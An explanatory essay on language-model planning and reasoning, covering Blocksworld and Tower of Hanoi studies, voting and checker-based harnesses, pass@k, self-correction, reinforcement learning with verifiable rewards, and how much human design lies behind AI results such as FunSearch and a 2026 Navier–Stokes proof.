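OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Within a week Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati had run it on the same 600 problems. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary ones and 52.8% of the disguised ones. In case the disguise had leaked into the training data, they made a new one from random strings, and o1-preview still solved 37.3% of the problems.

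The gains shrank on harder problems. o1-preview solved 26 of 110 problems that had up to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 actions. Given 100 problems with impossible goals, it identified 27 as impossible and wrote a complete, necessarily wrong plan for 54. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 of the original problems in a fraction of a second each on a personal computer. o1-preview took about 40 seconds for an ordinary problem and cost about $42 per hundred problems.

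In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues paired o1-preview with an external checker in a loop. Of the 110 larger Blocksworld problems, the model solved 26 without the checker and 108 within seven rounds with it. Its success rate rose from 12.7% to 43.6% in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze, and from 10% to 65% in travel planning.

They changed their claim to fit the evidence, now describing o1 as an approximate reasoner rather than an approximate retriever, and as a "significantly better–but still fallible" generator of plans for the loop. They still objected that its accuracy was not robust, that it cost too much, and that nothing guaranteed its answers. These are reasonable complaints about a system that might control something dangerous. But a system can plan without guaranteed answers, as human planners do. On the original test set,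 o1-preview planned in its written reasoning, which OpenAI kept hidden, without any outside check.

### Newer models against conventional planners

Those scores are now out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, made 360 new problems in eight domains, 45 in each. PlanBench's standard Blocksworld problems stop at five blocks, while the new ones go up to 477 blocks and some need plans of more than a thousand actions. Each model received the formal description, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes to avoid. It had no tools or feedback, and a program checked its plan only to grade it. The conventional planners had 30 minutes for each problem. The last column gives the results with every name replaced by a random string.

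| Model or planner | Solved, original names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (a common baseline) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a 2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's 11-problem lead over Scorpion Maidu is too small to show which is better. Judging from the scores in each domain, the two must disagree on at least 79 problems, so the standard error of the lead is around nine. Gemini did better on problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies (44 of 45 solved, against 23), while Scorpion Maidu did better on problems about planetary rovers (31 of 45, against 16). The planners also typically need only seconds on one processor core, whereas the models run on clusters of expensive chips. The test accepts any valid plan, but Corrêa and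 colleagues say conventional planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one.

Gemini's reasoning traces show that, despite the random names, it regularly recognised Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other domains from their structure alone. It never recognised the remaining four. It solved seven fewer problems than before in each group, 97 instead of 104 in the domains it recognised and 134 instead of 141 in those it didn't. Recognition therefore cannot explain most of its success, although the model may have learned general techniques from similar problems in training.

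This is direct evidence against the claim that language models cannot plan by themselves, because the network and its written reasoning produced the plans without help from a checker. A narrower claim still holds for models without long reasoning, since GPT-4.1 solved only 20 problems, and none after the change of names.

The result is also limited to problems that state their rules. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, which do not, a preview of the same Gemini model scored below 1% in the official harness.

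A model that writes a whole plan in advance can't adjust it when an action fails. In *LLM-BabyBench* (2025), models write routes through a grid of rooms, and software carries them out without reporting back. In one plan by Claude Opus 4.6, the 13th of 23 actions ran into an occupied cell, and because the model wasn't told, the plan repeated the action eight more times. *LLM-BabyBench* attributes such failures to models checking possible routes without keeping track of the ones they have ruled out, a diagnosis that rests mainly on a close reading of one response. A harness that reported each collision would have given the model a chance to replan.

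### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, researchers at Apple made the sceptical case again with a different puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255, and ten take 1,023.

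*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) asked reasoning models to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle without tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, began to fail at seven and almost never succeeded with eight. The accuracy of other reasoning models collapsed in a similar way, both on this puzzle and on three others. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the models began to write shorter reasoning traces, although they were well within their output limits.

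The researchers then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. Performance still collapsed at about the same point. The researchers took this as a sign that the models have trouble following logical steps, since carrying out a procedure should be easier than inventing one.

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, saw the paper as confirming his argument since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and break down outside it. He conceded that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but replied that people invented computers to do such work reliably, and that a general intelligence should combine human adaptability with a machine's reliability. He concluded that language models are no substitute for well-specified conventional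 algorithms. That is a good reason not to use a bare model for the puzzle, but it doesn't apply to a system that can run such an algorithm.

Critics also objected that the longest solutions were too long for the models to write out. If a move takes about ten tokens, 13 disks need some 80,000 tokens, more than the models' limit of 64,000. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped towers of more than 12 disks and pointed out that errors start much earlier. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. They also ran DeepSeek-R1 without random sampling, and it did slightly worse.

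Compounding errors don't fully explain the collapse either. Eight disks need about twice as many moves as seven, so with a constant error rate per move, the chance of success should be roughly squared. According to Marcus, Claude scored a little under 80% with seven disks, so it should have scored around 60% with eight, but its score fell to nearly zero. The shrinking traces may be part of the explanation.

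A second objection concerned River Crossing, in which actors and their agents have to share a small boat. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of Apple's puzzles had no solution, so no model could have passed them. The Apple researchers now count only puzzles with fewer than six pairs of people. They reply that most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 crossings. The objection doesn't explain the failures on these smaller puzzles.

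*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) changed the form of the answer by asking several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that would print the 32,767-move solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The models did so with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, although the test was preliminary and the comment gives no exact scores. The comment also argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move in the puzzle is a trivial decision.

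Shojaee and colleagues had deliberately excluded tools. Programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data, they say, so writing one shows little about reasoning, just as a student who solves an integral with software hasn't shown an understanding of calculus. They are right that the models could have recalled the Lua programs. But this also weakens their experiment as a test of planning. If the models had already learned the algorithm, putting it in the prompt added no information, and they failed at executing a long procedure in text. The researchers answer that supplying the algorithm didn't help on a less familiar checkers puzzle either, which again points to execution as the obstacle.

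So the network and its written reasoning failed to carry out a long procedure without errors. With code, the model supplied the method and an interpreter could make the moves. Later models also do better unaided. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 without tools wrote a valid 1,729-step plan for a set of lifts.

### A million moves without an error

Five months after Apple's paper, a team mainly from Cognizant AI Lab solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without long reasoning (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*).

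In MAKER, each call to the model covers a single move rather than the whole solution. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of all the disks and a strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it is to make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. With two disks, the small disk goes from the first peg to the second, the large one goes from the first to the third, and the small one then goes to the third. The model returns the next move and the new position, which the harness passes to the next call.

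Apple's prompt required only a list of moves. A model that writes nothing else has to work out where the disks are from the moves it has written so far. In MAKER, the model can always read the current position, just as the order of the books is written down in the shelf puzzle.

Even so, a small error rate would be fatal over a million moves, so MAKER takes a vote on each one. It samples answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose that a single answer is right with probability p, which is more than one half, and that all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. The chance of getting all s moves right is then

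P = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]^(−s)

For 1,048,575 moves, the formula gives:

| Required lead, k | 99% of answers right | 99.9% of answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | over 99.99% |

Requiring a lead of one more vote makes a wrong decision about a hundred times rarer in the first column and a thousand times rarer in the second, so the lead a task needs grows only with the logarithm of its length. Keeping the cost down depends on splitting the task this finely. If each call had to produce many moves, two answers would rarely match exactly, and the cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call.

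GPT-4.1 mini got about one in a thousand answers of normal length wrong, and the team chose k = 3. The run finished without a mistake.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which they mostly were. The model got no position wrong in both of two trial runs on the same 10,000 positions. MAKER also discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the model's reasoning tended to be confused in answers that long. One move still took 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong answers, the model had read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and taken the bottom disk for the top one. If most of the answers had shared that mistake, voting would have selected the wrong move.

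The human designers supplied a great deal:

- the strategy, although Meyerson and colleagues note that it is the one models most often suggest themselves
- the division into single moves, and the decision about what each call needs to see
- the voting rule and the software that carries the position forward
- a format check, which also makes sure that each of the 20 disks appears exactly once but doesn't test whether the move is legal
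- the choice of model and of k, which they based on trial answers they could compare with the known solution

The model read a position, applied a rule and wrote down the result. Nothing in the system had to plan during the run, and Meyerson and colleagues say they were testing execution, not insight. A short conventional program would produce the same list of moves with very little computation. The experiment is still strong evidence against the idea that errors must derail any long process built on language models. It also qualifies Apple's finding about the supplied algorithm, because it shows that a weaker kind of model can follow an algorithm for a million steps if a harness keeps track of the position and uses voting to correct the model's errors.

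The same team has begun to give the model some of the designers' work, letting it decide how to break up a problem. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, copies of GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to split a problem in two, voted on the proposals, solved the pieces and combined the answers. People still fixed this procedure and the maximum number of levels of splitting. The system multiplied five-digit numbers without error and got about 95% of six-digit multiplications right.

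## Repeated sampling and answer checkers

MAKER settled each move by a vote, which works when the right answer is the most common one. On a hard problem, the right answer may turn up once in a hundred attempts, and a vote would discard it. A harness can still use that answer if it has a checker, such as a set of tests, to identify it. The result then depends on the checker as well as the model.

### What pass@k measures

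Pass@k, which Kim and colleagues used to compare harnesses, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from c successes in n recorded attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that putting the observed success rate, c/n, into the formula for pass@k gives figures that are too low on average, because bad luck in the sample lowers the result by more than equally good luck raises it. The paper's estimator avoids this bias by calculating the share of all possible sets of k recorded attempts that include a success. If one of 20 attempts succeeded, half of all sets of ten include it, so the estimate of pass@10 is 50%, whereas putting 5% into the formula gives 40%.

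If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 100 attempts will include a right answer 99.4% of the time. But about 95 of the answers will be wrong, and pass@k assumes that someone can identify a right one. It therefore measures a model paired with an *oracle verifier*, a checker that is always right. A real checker can at best match that score on the same attempts.

Pass@k also counts lucky guesses as successes. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a mathematics test whose answers had only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, a model with no special training in reasoning got every problem right at least once. Random guessing among 30 values would find the right one within 128 attempts about 99% of the time. Guessing is much less likely to succeed when the answer is a program that has to pass many tests, and it almost never succeeds when the answer is a formal proof.

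### A checker that accepts one wrong answer in twenty

Now suppose that the harness keeps sampling until a checker accepts an answer. The checker accepts every right answer, but also a fraction f of the wrong ones. The chance that the accepted answer is right is

p / [p + (1 − p)·f]

If p and f are both 5%, this is 0.05/0.0975, or about 51%. The formula does not include the number of attempts. More attempts make the system more likely to return an answer, but that answer is no more likely to be right.

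| Success rate of one attempt | Checker accepts 5% of wrong answers | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 51% | 84% | 98% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

The entries give the chance that the first accepted answer is right. That chance is about one half whenever the model's success rate is low and equal to the checker's error rate. So a checker that works well on easy problems can be nearly useless on hard ones, where repeated sampling could help most.

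### Thousands of attempts at one problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated sampling alone could improve a model's results. They use "coverage" for the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is right.

| Model and task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, repairing software (SWE-bench Lite) | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
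| Gemma-2B, competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M, mathematics problems | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |

The best system at the time solved 43% of the SWE-bench Lite problems in one attempt. Repeated attempts with one model could also cost less than a single attempt with another. In the same harness, the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems with five attempts at each, for about $11 in total, while GPT-4o solved 24% with one attempt at each, for $39.

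The 57% for Pythia is suspect because some of the correct answers may have been guesses. The model has only 160 million weights, many answers in the test are short numbers, and the researchers did not check its reasoning by hand. On competitive programming, where guessing doesn't work, none of the eight Pythia models solved any problem in 10,000 attempts.

Without an automatic checker, most of the coverage did not lead to correct final answers. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage of the mathematics problems rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Brown and colleagues tried to pick out the right answers with a majority vote, a reward model (a network trained to score answers), and the two combined. Over the same range, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

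Guessing doesn't fully explain this gap. The researchers read 105 of the same model's reasoning traces that had reached correct answers on easier, school-level problems, and over 90% were valid. The model had produced sound solutions, but the selection methods often failed to find them.

They also found an error in the answer key for one school problem. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave the key's wrong answer in 10,000 attempts, but the much smaller 8B model gave it at least three times and so got credit for solving the problem.

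### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Unit tests are the usual checker for code. They run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often wrong programs pass such tests. HumanEval is a set of short Python exercises with a few tests each, and HumanEval+ adds many more tests to the same exercises. The researchers used the original tests as the checker and the larger set to decide whether a program was correct.

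Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. In one exercise, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution that turned decimals into whole numbers passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

For many of the weaker models, a program that passed the original tests was still less likely to be correct than GPT-4o's first attempt. No number of attempts can close that gap, because each new program that passes is just as likely to be wrong.

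Stroebl and colleagues also worked out how many attempts are worth making when a right program earns one point and a wrong one that passes the tests loses points. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared. At a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. Further attempts lowered the score because the models solved the easy exercises within the first few, and more of the passing programs were wrong on the hard exercises that remained.

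The ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers. The tests and the model determine how low it is. Most of the effect came from a subset of exercises with poor tests, so writing better tests would help more than limiting attempts. The calculation covers only independent attempts, whereas a harness that reports each failure to the model, as LLM-Modulo does, can raise the success rate from one attempt to the next.

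### Checkers outside the benchmark

Some of these checkers are available to anyone with a real problem, while others exist only because a researcher already has the solution.

| Checker | Is it available in real use? | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker, such as Lean | Yes, once someone has stated the problem formally | The formal statement may not match the intended question |
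| A project's existing tests | Yes | They miss errors that no test covers |
| Tests written together with the known fix | Rarely | They can still miss errors |
| Answer key | No, unless the problem is already solved | The key may contain mistakes |
| Review by a person or a model | Yes | Reviewers overlook mistakes, or share them |

The tests that decide whether a SWE-bench repair works come from developers who had already fixed the problem. A programmer with an unsolved bug has the project's older tests, but would usually have to write new ones for the bug itself. The 56% on SWE-bench Lite is therefore a score for the model, the harness and tests that the programmer would not have. A working repair was often among the 250 attempts, but the programmer might not have been able to identify it.

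Proof checkers come closest to a real oracle, which is one reason so many of the mathematical discoveries of 2026 came with Lean proofs. Test suites can accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same repair. In their competitive programming set, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one solution listed as correct in the dataset. Wrongly accepting an answer is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because it ends the search with a mistake instead of prompting another attempt.

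### Self-correction with and without the answer key

A model can also check its own answers. Several papers from 2023 reported that models improved their answers after reviewing them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) found that some of these gains came from the answer key. The harness compared each answer with the key and stopped once the answer was right, so the model never had the chance to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

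Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with the key and then without it, so in the second case the model had to decide whether to change its answer. All figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Model and test | First answer | After review, with the key | After two reviews, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
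| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

GPT-3.5's gain on the common-sense questions required hardly any reasoning. Each question has five options, so a model told its answer is wrong can pick another. Two random picks from the other four would include the right option half the time, which would raise the score from 75.8% to about 88%.

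Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones on the mathematics test. Whether a long chain of reasoning recovers from errors depends on this balance. Rewording the request for a review didn't turn the loss into a gain for GPT-4-Turbo or Llama-2, the two models on which the researchers tried it.

They also tested a debate in which three copies of ChatGPT criticised each other's answers. The debate got 83.0% of the school mathematics problems right using nine responses in total, while a majority vote among nine independent answers got 88.2%. Much of the debate's advantage over a single answer came from having more responses to choose from. A fair test of a self-correction method therefore has to give the alternative the same amount of computation.

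### Five olympiad problems out of six

Two years later, a newer model did much better at checking its own work. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems that each require a full proof. After the 2025 contest, MathArena had each of several models write 32 solutions to every problem and choose its best, which people then graded. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

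Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used the same three models and solved five of the six problems with each. Their harness works like this:

1. The model writes a solution. The prompt asks for rigour and tells it to report partial results if it cannot find a complete proof.
2. The model reviews the solution and tries to improve it.
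3. The same model, with a prompt that casts it as a strict grader, goes through the proof step by step. It lists critical errors and gaps in the justification, without fixing them.
4. In an optional step, the model rereads the list and deletes mistaken complaints.
5. The model revises the proof in response to the list, and the harness returns to step 3.
6. The harness accepts a proof that passes the check five times and rejects one that keeps failing.

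Gemini could write at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning in one call and almost always used them all on its first attempt, but the harness gave it a new allowance at each later step. The harness also separated solving from grading and set the standard of proof and the rule for stopping. If a check misses a fatal error one time in five, five independent checks all miss it only 0.03% of the time. But repeating the check helps little if the model consistently misses that kind of error.

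The researchers switched off web search, code and all other tools. At first they also gave Gemini two hints, to try induction on the first problem and analytic geometry on the second. It later solved both without the hints, using more computation. The mathematical ideas in the final results therefore came from the models.

All three models failed on the sixth problem. Gemini's attempt relied on the false assumption that each tile in a grid had to lie entirely to the left or right of certain empty squares, but a tile can lie to the left in one row and to the right in another.

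Huang and Yang attribute the improvement over MathArena's scores to their pipeline. That is reasonable if the extra computation counts as part of the pipeline, but they don't compare the pipeline with a simpler method that uses as many tokens. They also ran the procedure several times on a problem if necessary, but don't say how often. 31.6% is not Gemini's pass@32, because the model had to choose a single solution and may have passed over better ones.

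The 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students provides cleaner evidence because it took place after the pipeline's code was released. When MathArena ran that code on the competition, Gemini scored 94.5% with the pipeline, compared with 57.7% alone. The higher score would have placed it third among the 434 human participants.

These results are evidence against the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not produce olympiad proofs, since no outside tool or answer key contributed to them. They don't refute the claim that it could not do so reliably in a single response. They also limit what the 2023 study of self-correction, which rightly included "yet" in its title, can support today, because that study tested older models with a simpler review procedure.

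### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Developers also use checkers to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes several attempts at a problem, a checker marks them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The trained model then works without the checker. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives the model new abilities or only makes it more reliable, a question that also arises with a better harness.

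Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts at each problem on one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems before training than after it. In another run, training raised the share of training problems solved on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the original model sets the limit on what the trained one can do. Learning from a stronger model's reasoning traces did not have this limit.

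The training method helps explain the result, because the model gets no useful signal from a problem on which every attempt fails. Yue and colleagues used eight attempts per problem in their own training runs. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts include a success only about 8% of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the losses concentrated on problems like this, where correct answers are too rare to appear reliably during training. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, also found that more questions lost their correct solutions after training than gained one. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models the loss at high k mathematically, as a trade-off for a better single-attempt score.

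Critics replied that the original models' scores at high k included lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, one of the contests in the study, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this and read the reasoning behind the original model's rarest successes on that contest. For five of the six problems they could judge clearly, at least one of the model's solutions was valid. They found the same pattern in programming, where tests rule out most guesses.

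*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if its answer was right and another model approved its reasoning. By that measure, the original model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning, while the trained model's reasoning was consistently rigorous. The judge was a small model, so it was an imperfect verifier. The two findings are compatible, because a model can produce one valid solution in hundreds of attempts and still reason badly in most of the attempts that reach the right answer.

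Later experiments found clearer gains. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. With up to 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 33 problems that the original model never solved, while the original solved only one that the trained model never did. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents became able to solve new tasks that require combining several uses of a tool. They improved mainly in how they reasoned about what they found, rather than in how they searched.

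Whether training expands a model's abilities seems to depend on what the model already knows and which problems it trains on:

- *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial reasoning tasks to control what the model had seen. Pass@128 rose only when earlier training had left room for improvement and the new problems were difficult but not out of reach.
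- In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts. A model that had the separate skills but had never seen them combined did not improve. The paper acknowledges that another study did get models to combine skills in this way.
- *INFUSER* (2026) kept its trained model ahead on four mathematics tests at every number of attempts up to 128. On a test of general reasoning, the original model caught up at four attempts.

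The claim that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond what it could already do is therefore too strong, although it describes many of the 2025 training runs well. The claim also matters less in practice than it seems to. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1% to 90%, pass@256 rises only from about 92% to 100%, but someone without a checker goes from almost always getting a wrong answer to getting a right one 90% of the time.

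### Tasks that nobody can check automatically

AI should improve faster on tasks that have checkers, since both repeated sampling and this kind of training depend on them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They point out that most tests of whether AI could automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify. In their own first tests, leading agents carried out open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the tests with better models and harnesses.

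The rejected papers are evidence about whole systems, since the agents had harnesses. They don't show whether the agents lacked research ability or lacked feedback on what was wrong. Human researchers usually get comments from colleagues before submitting a paper. Giving the agents the reviewers' comments and a chance to revise would help separate these explanations, though the reviewers would then be part of the system.

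A task can also move from one kind to the other. Brown and colleagues suggest translating informal mathematics into Lean so that a proof checker can verify it. The olympiad proofs were in ordinary English, which no proof checker can read, but repeated reviews by the model itself were enough for five of the six problems. A research paper also has to address a worthwhile question, and a grader that checks the argument line by line would not test for that.

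## How much human design is inside an AI achievement

People chose the problem in almost every AI success, and they often also divided up the work or wrote the program that checked the answers. A sceptic can therefore accept that a system solved a problem and still object that the intelligence in the solution belongs to the people who built the system.

### Borrowed intelligence

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation on any subject. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour, so a huge team could in principle list every one in which the machine's side makes sense. After each remark, the machine finds the listed conversations that began the same way, picks one at random and types its next line. It always replies sensibly, but Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought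 of every reply, including any clever puns.

His second example is Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones borrows the grandmasters' intelligence during the game, whereas the machine's programmers finished their work before the conversation began. An AI system can borrow in both ways, since its developers can build in knowledge beforehand or steer the system while it runs.

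Block took the machine to show that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, a thorough enough behavioural test might expose borrowed intelligence without anyone examining how the system works.

Nobody could build Block's machine because its list of replies would be too long. Even if each word of a hundred-word exchange had only two sensible options, the list would need about 10³⁰ entries. GPT-3, by comparison, has 175 billion weights. A language model may have memorised many passages, but it cannot have a stored reply for every conversation. Block also denied that his argument applies to every machine that people design. He wrote that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence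 would be its own, just as a person's intelligence is their own even though their parents helped to develop it.

A component's name can hide how little it does. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". In a passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces, he suggests renaming the main loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone can still be convinced that it understands something. The advice also applies to modern harnesses, which have parts called "planner", "memory" and "critic". A "critic" might be a program that checks whether an answer is in the right format, or a model that finds a subtle error in a proof.

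François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a known task does not by itself measure intelligence, because developers can "buy" that skill by building in knowledge or adding training data. If an engineer works out how to solve one kind of IQ question and programs the method, the program may get a perfect score, but "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's". For Chollet, intelligence is the ability that let the engineer solve an unfamiliar problem.

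This is also his answer to the complaint that critics raise the standard whenever a computer masters something new. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it, which a chess program may not have.

Chollet's remedy is to test for developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. He notes that this is the same as ordinary generalization if the developer counts as part of the system. He doesn't object to measuring skill alone when the task is the goal. Someone who only wants a proof needs to know whether it is correct, and can ignore whose intelligence produced it.

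### Six questions to ask about a result

These arguments suggest an audit of any impressive result:

- Who chose the problem, and how many others did they try?
- Who split it into steps?
- Who wrote the hints, before or during the run?
- Who supplied the verifier?
- Who selected the output?
- Would the same setup work on a task that neither the system nor its builders had seen?

Different kinds of human help affect different claims about AI. If people chose the problem, the result is poor evidence that AI can direct its own research, but choosing a problem doesn't supply any of the proof. A hint, however, can contain the decisive idea. Selecting the best of many outputs matters most when recognising a good answer takes judgement, and much less when a proof checker can do it.

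We can't measure the human share of an AI achievement by simply subtracting the human contributions. If a problem needed both a hint and a strong model, removing either one would leave no solution, so either could be given all the credit. Removing one contribution and running the system again is more informative. Huang and Yang's olympiad results held up under this test, since Gemini solved two problems first with hints and later without them.

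### FunSearch and the evaluator

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), depends heavily on its human setup. One of the problems it was applied to resembles the card game Set. Each card has several features, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, their values are all the same or all different. The task is to find the largest collection of cards that contains no set.

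With eight features there are 3⁸ = 6,561 cards. The researchers wrote a program that goes through the cards in order of priority and keeps each one unless it would complete a set. The language model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities. An evaluator, also written by people, ran each version and counted the cards it kept. The harness put high-scoring versions back into the prompt for the model to improve. FunSearch eventually found a collection of 512 cards; the largest previously known had 496.

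The researchers did a substantial part of the work by turning a question about an enormous number of possible collections into a search for one short function that could be scored automatically. But they did not know how to get 512 cards, so they could not have built the answer in. Someone could measure the model's share by keeping the rest of the setup and replacing the model with random changes to the code.

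AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 successor, needs less of this preparation because it can rewrite whole programs instead of one function. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. People still had to supply the evaluator. These successes are evidence that a model can improve solutions when someone has defined what counts as better, but they don't show whether it could have written a good definition itself.

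### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions must stay smooth or can "blow up", reaching unlimited speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that such a flow can blow up under a smooth outside force. A version of the proof has been checked in Lean.

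OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September its staff heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and proving any one of them is enough. Versions A and B state that flows stay smooth, while C and D state that they can break down. The staff gave different versions to different groups of agents, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

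The staff also assigned some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and proved that solutions to these equations can blow up with no outside force. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They encouraged groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex to collect each group's most useful insights and share them with the others. The group that found the proof had this help and about 10,000 agents. It finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

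People managed the search, and their decision to concentrate on Navier–Stokes may have been essential. But the agents produced about 130 billion tokens on the problem, roughly as much text as a million books. Nobody could have read more than a small fraction of that in four days, which limits how detailed the staff's guidance could be. The insights the staff passed on came from the agents, and merging notes or trying several approaches is useful in any field.

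OpenAI did not report a second run without this management, so nobody knows whether the agents needed it. The Euler result is better evidence of what the agents could do unaided, because OpenAI mentions no steering of that smaller group.

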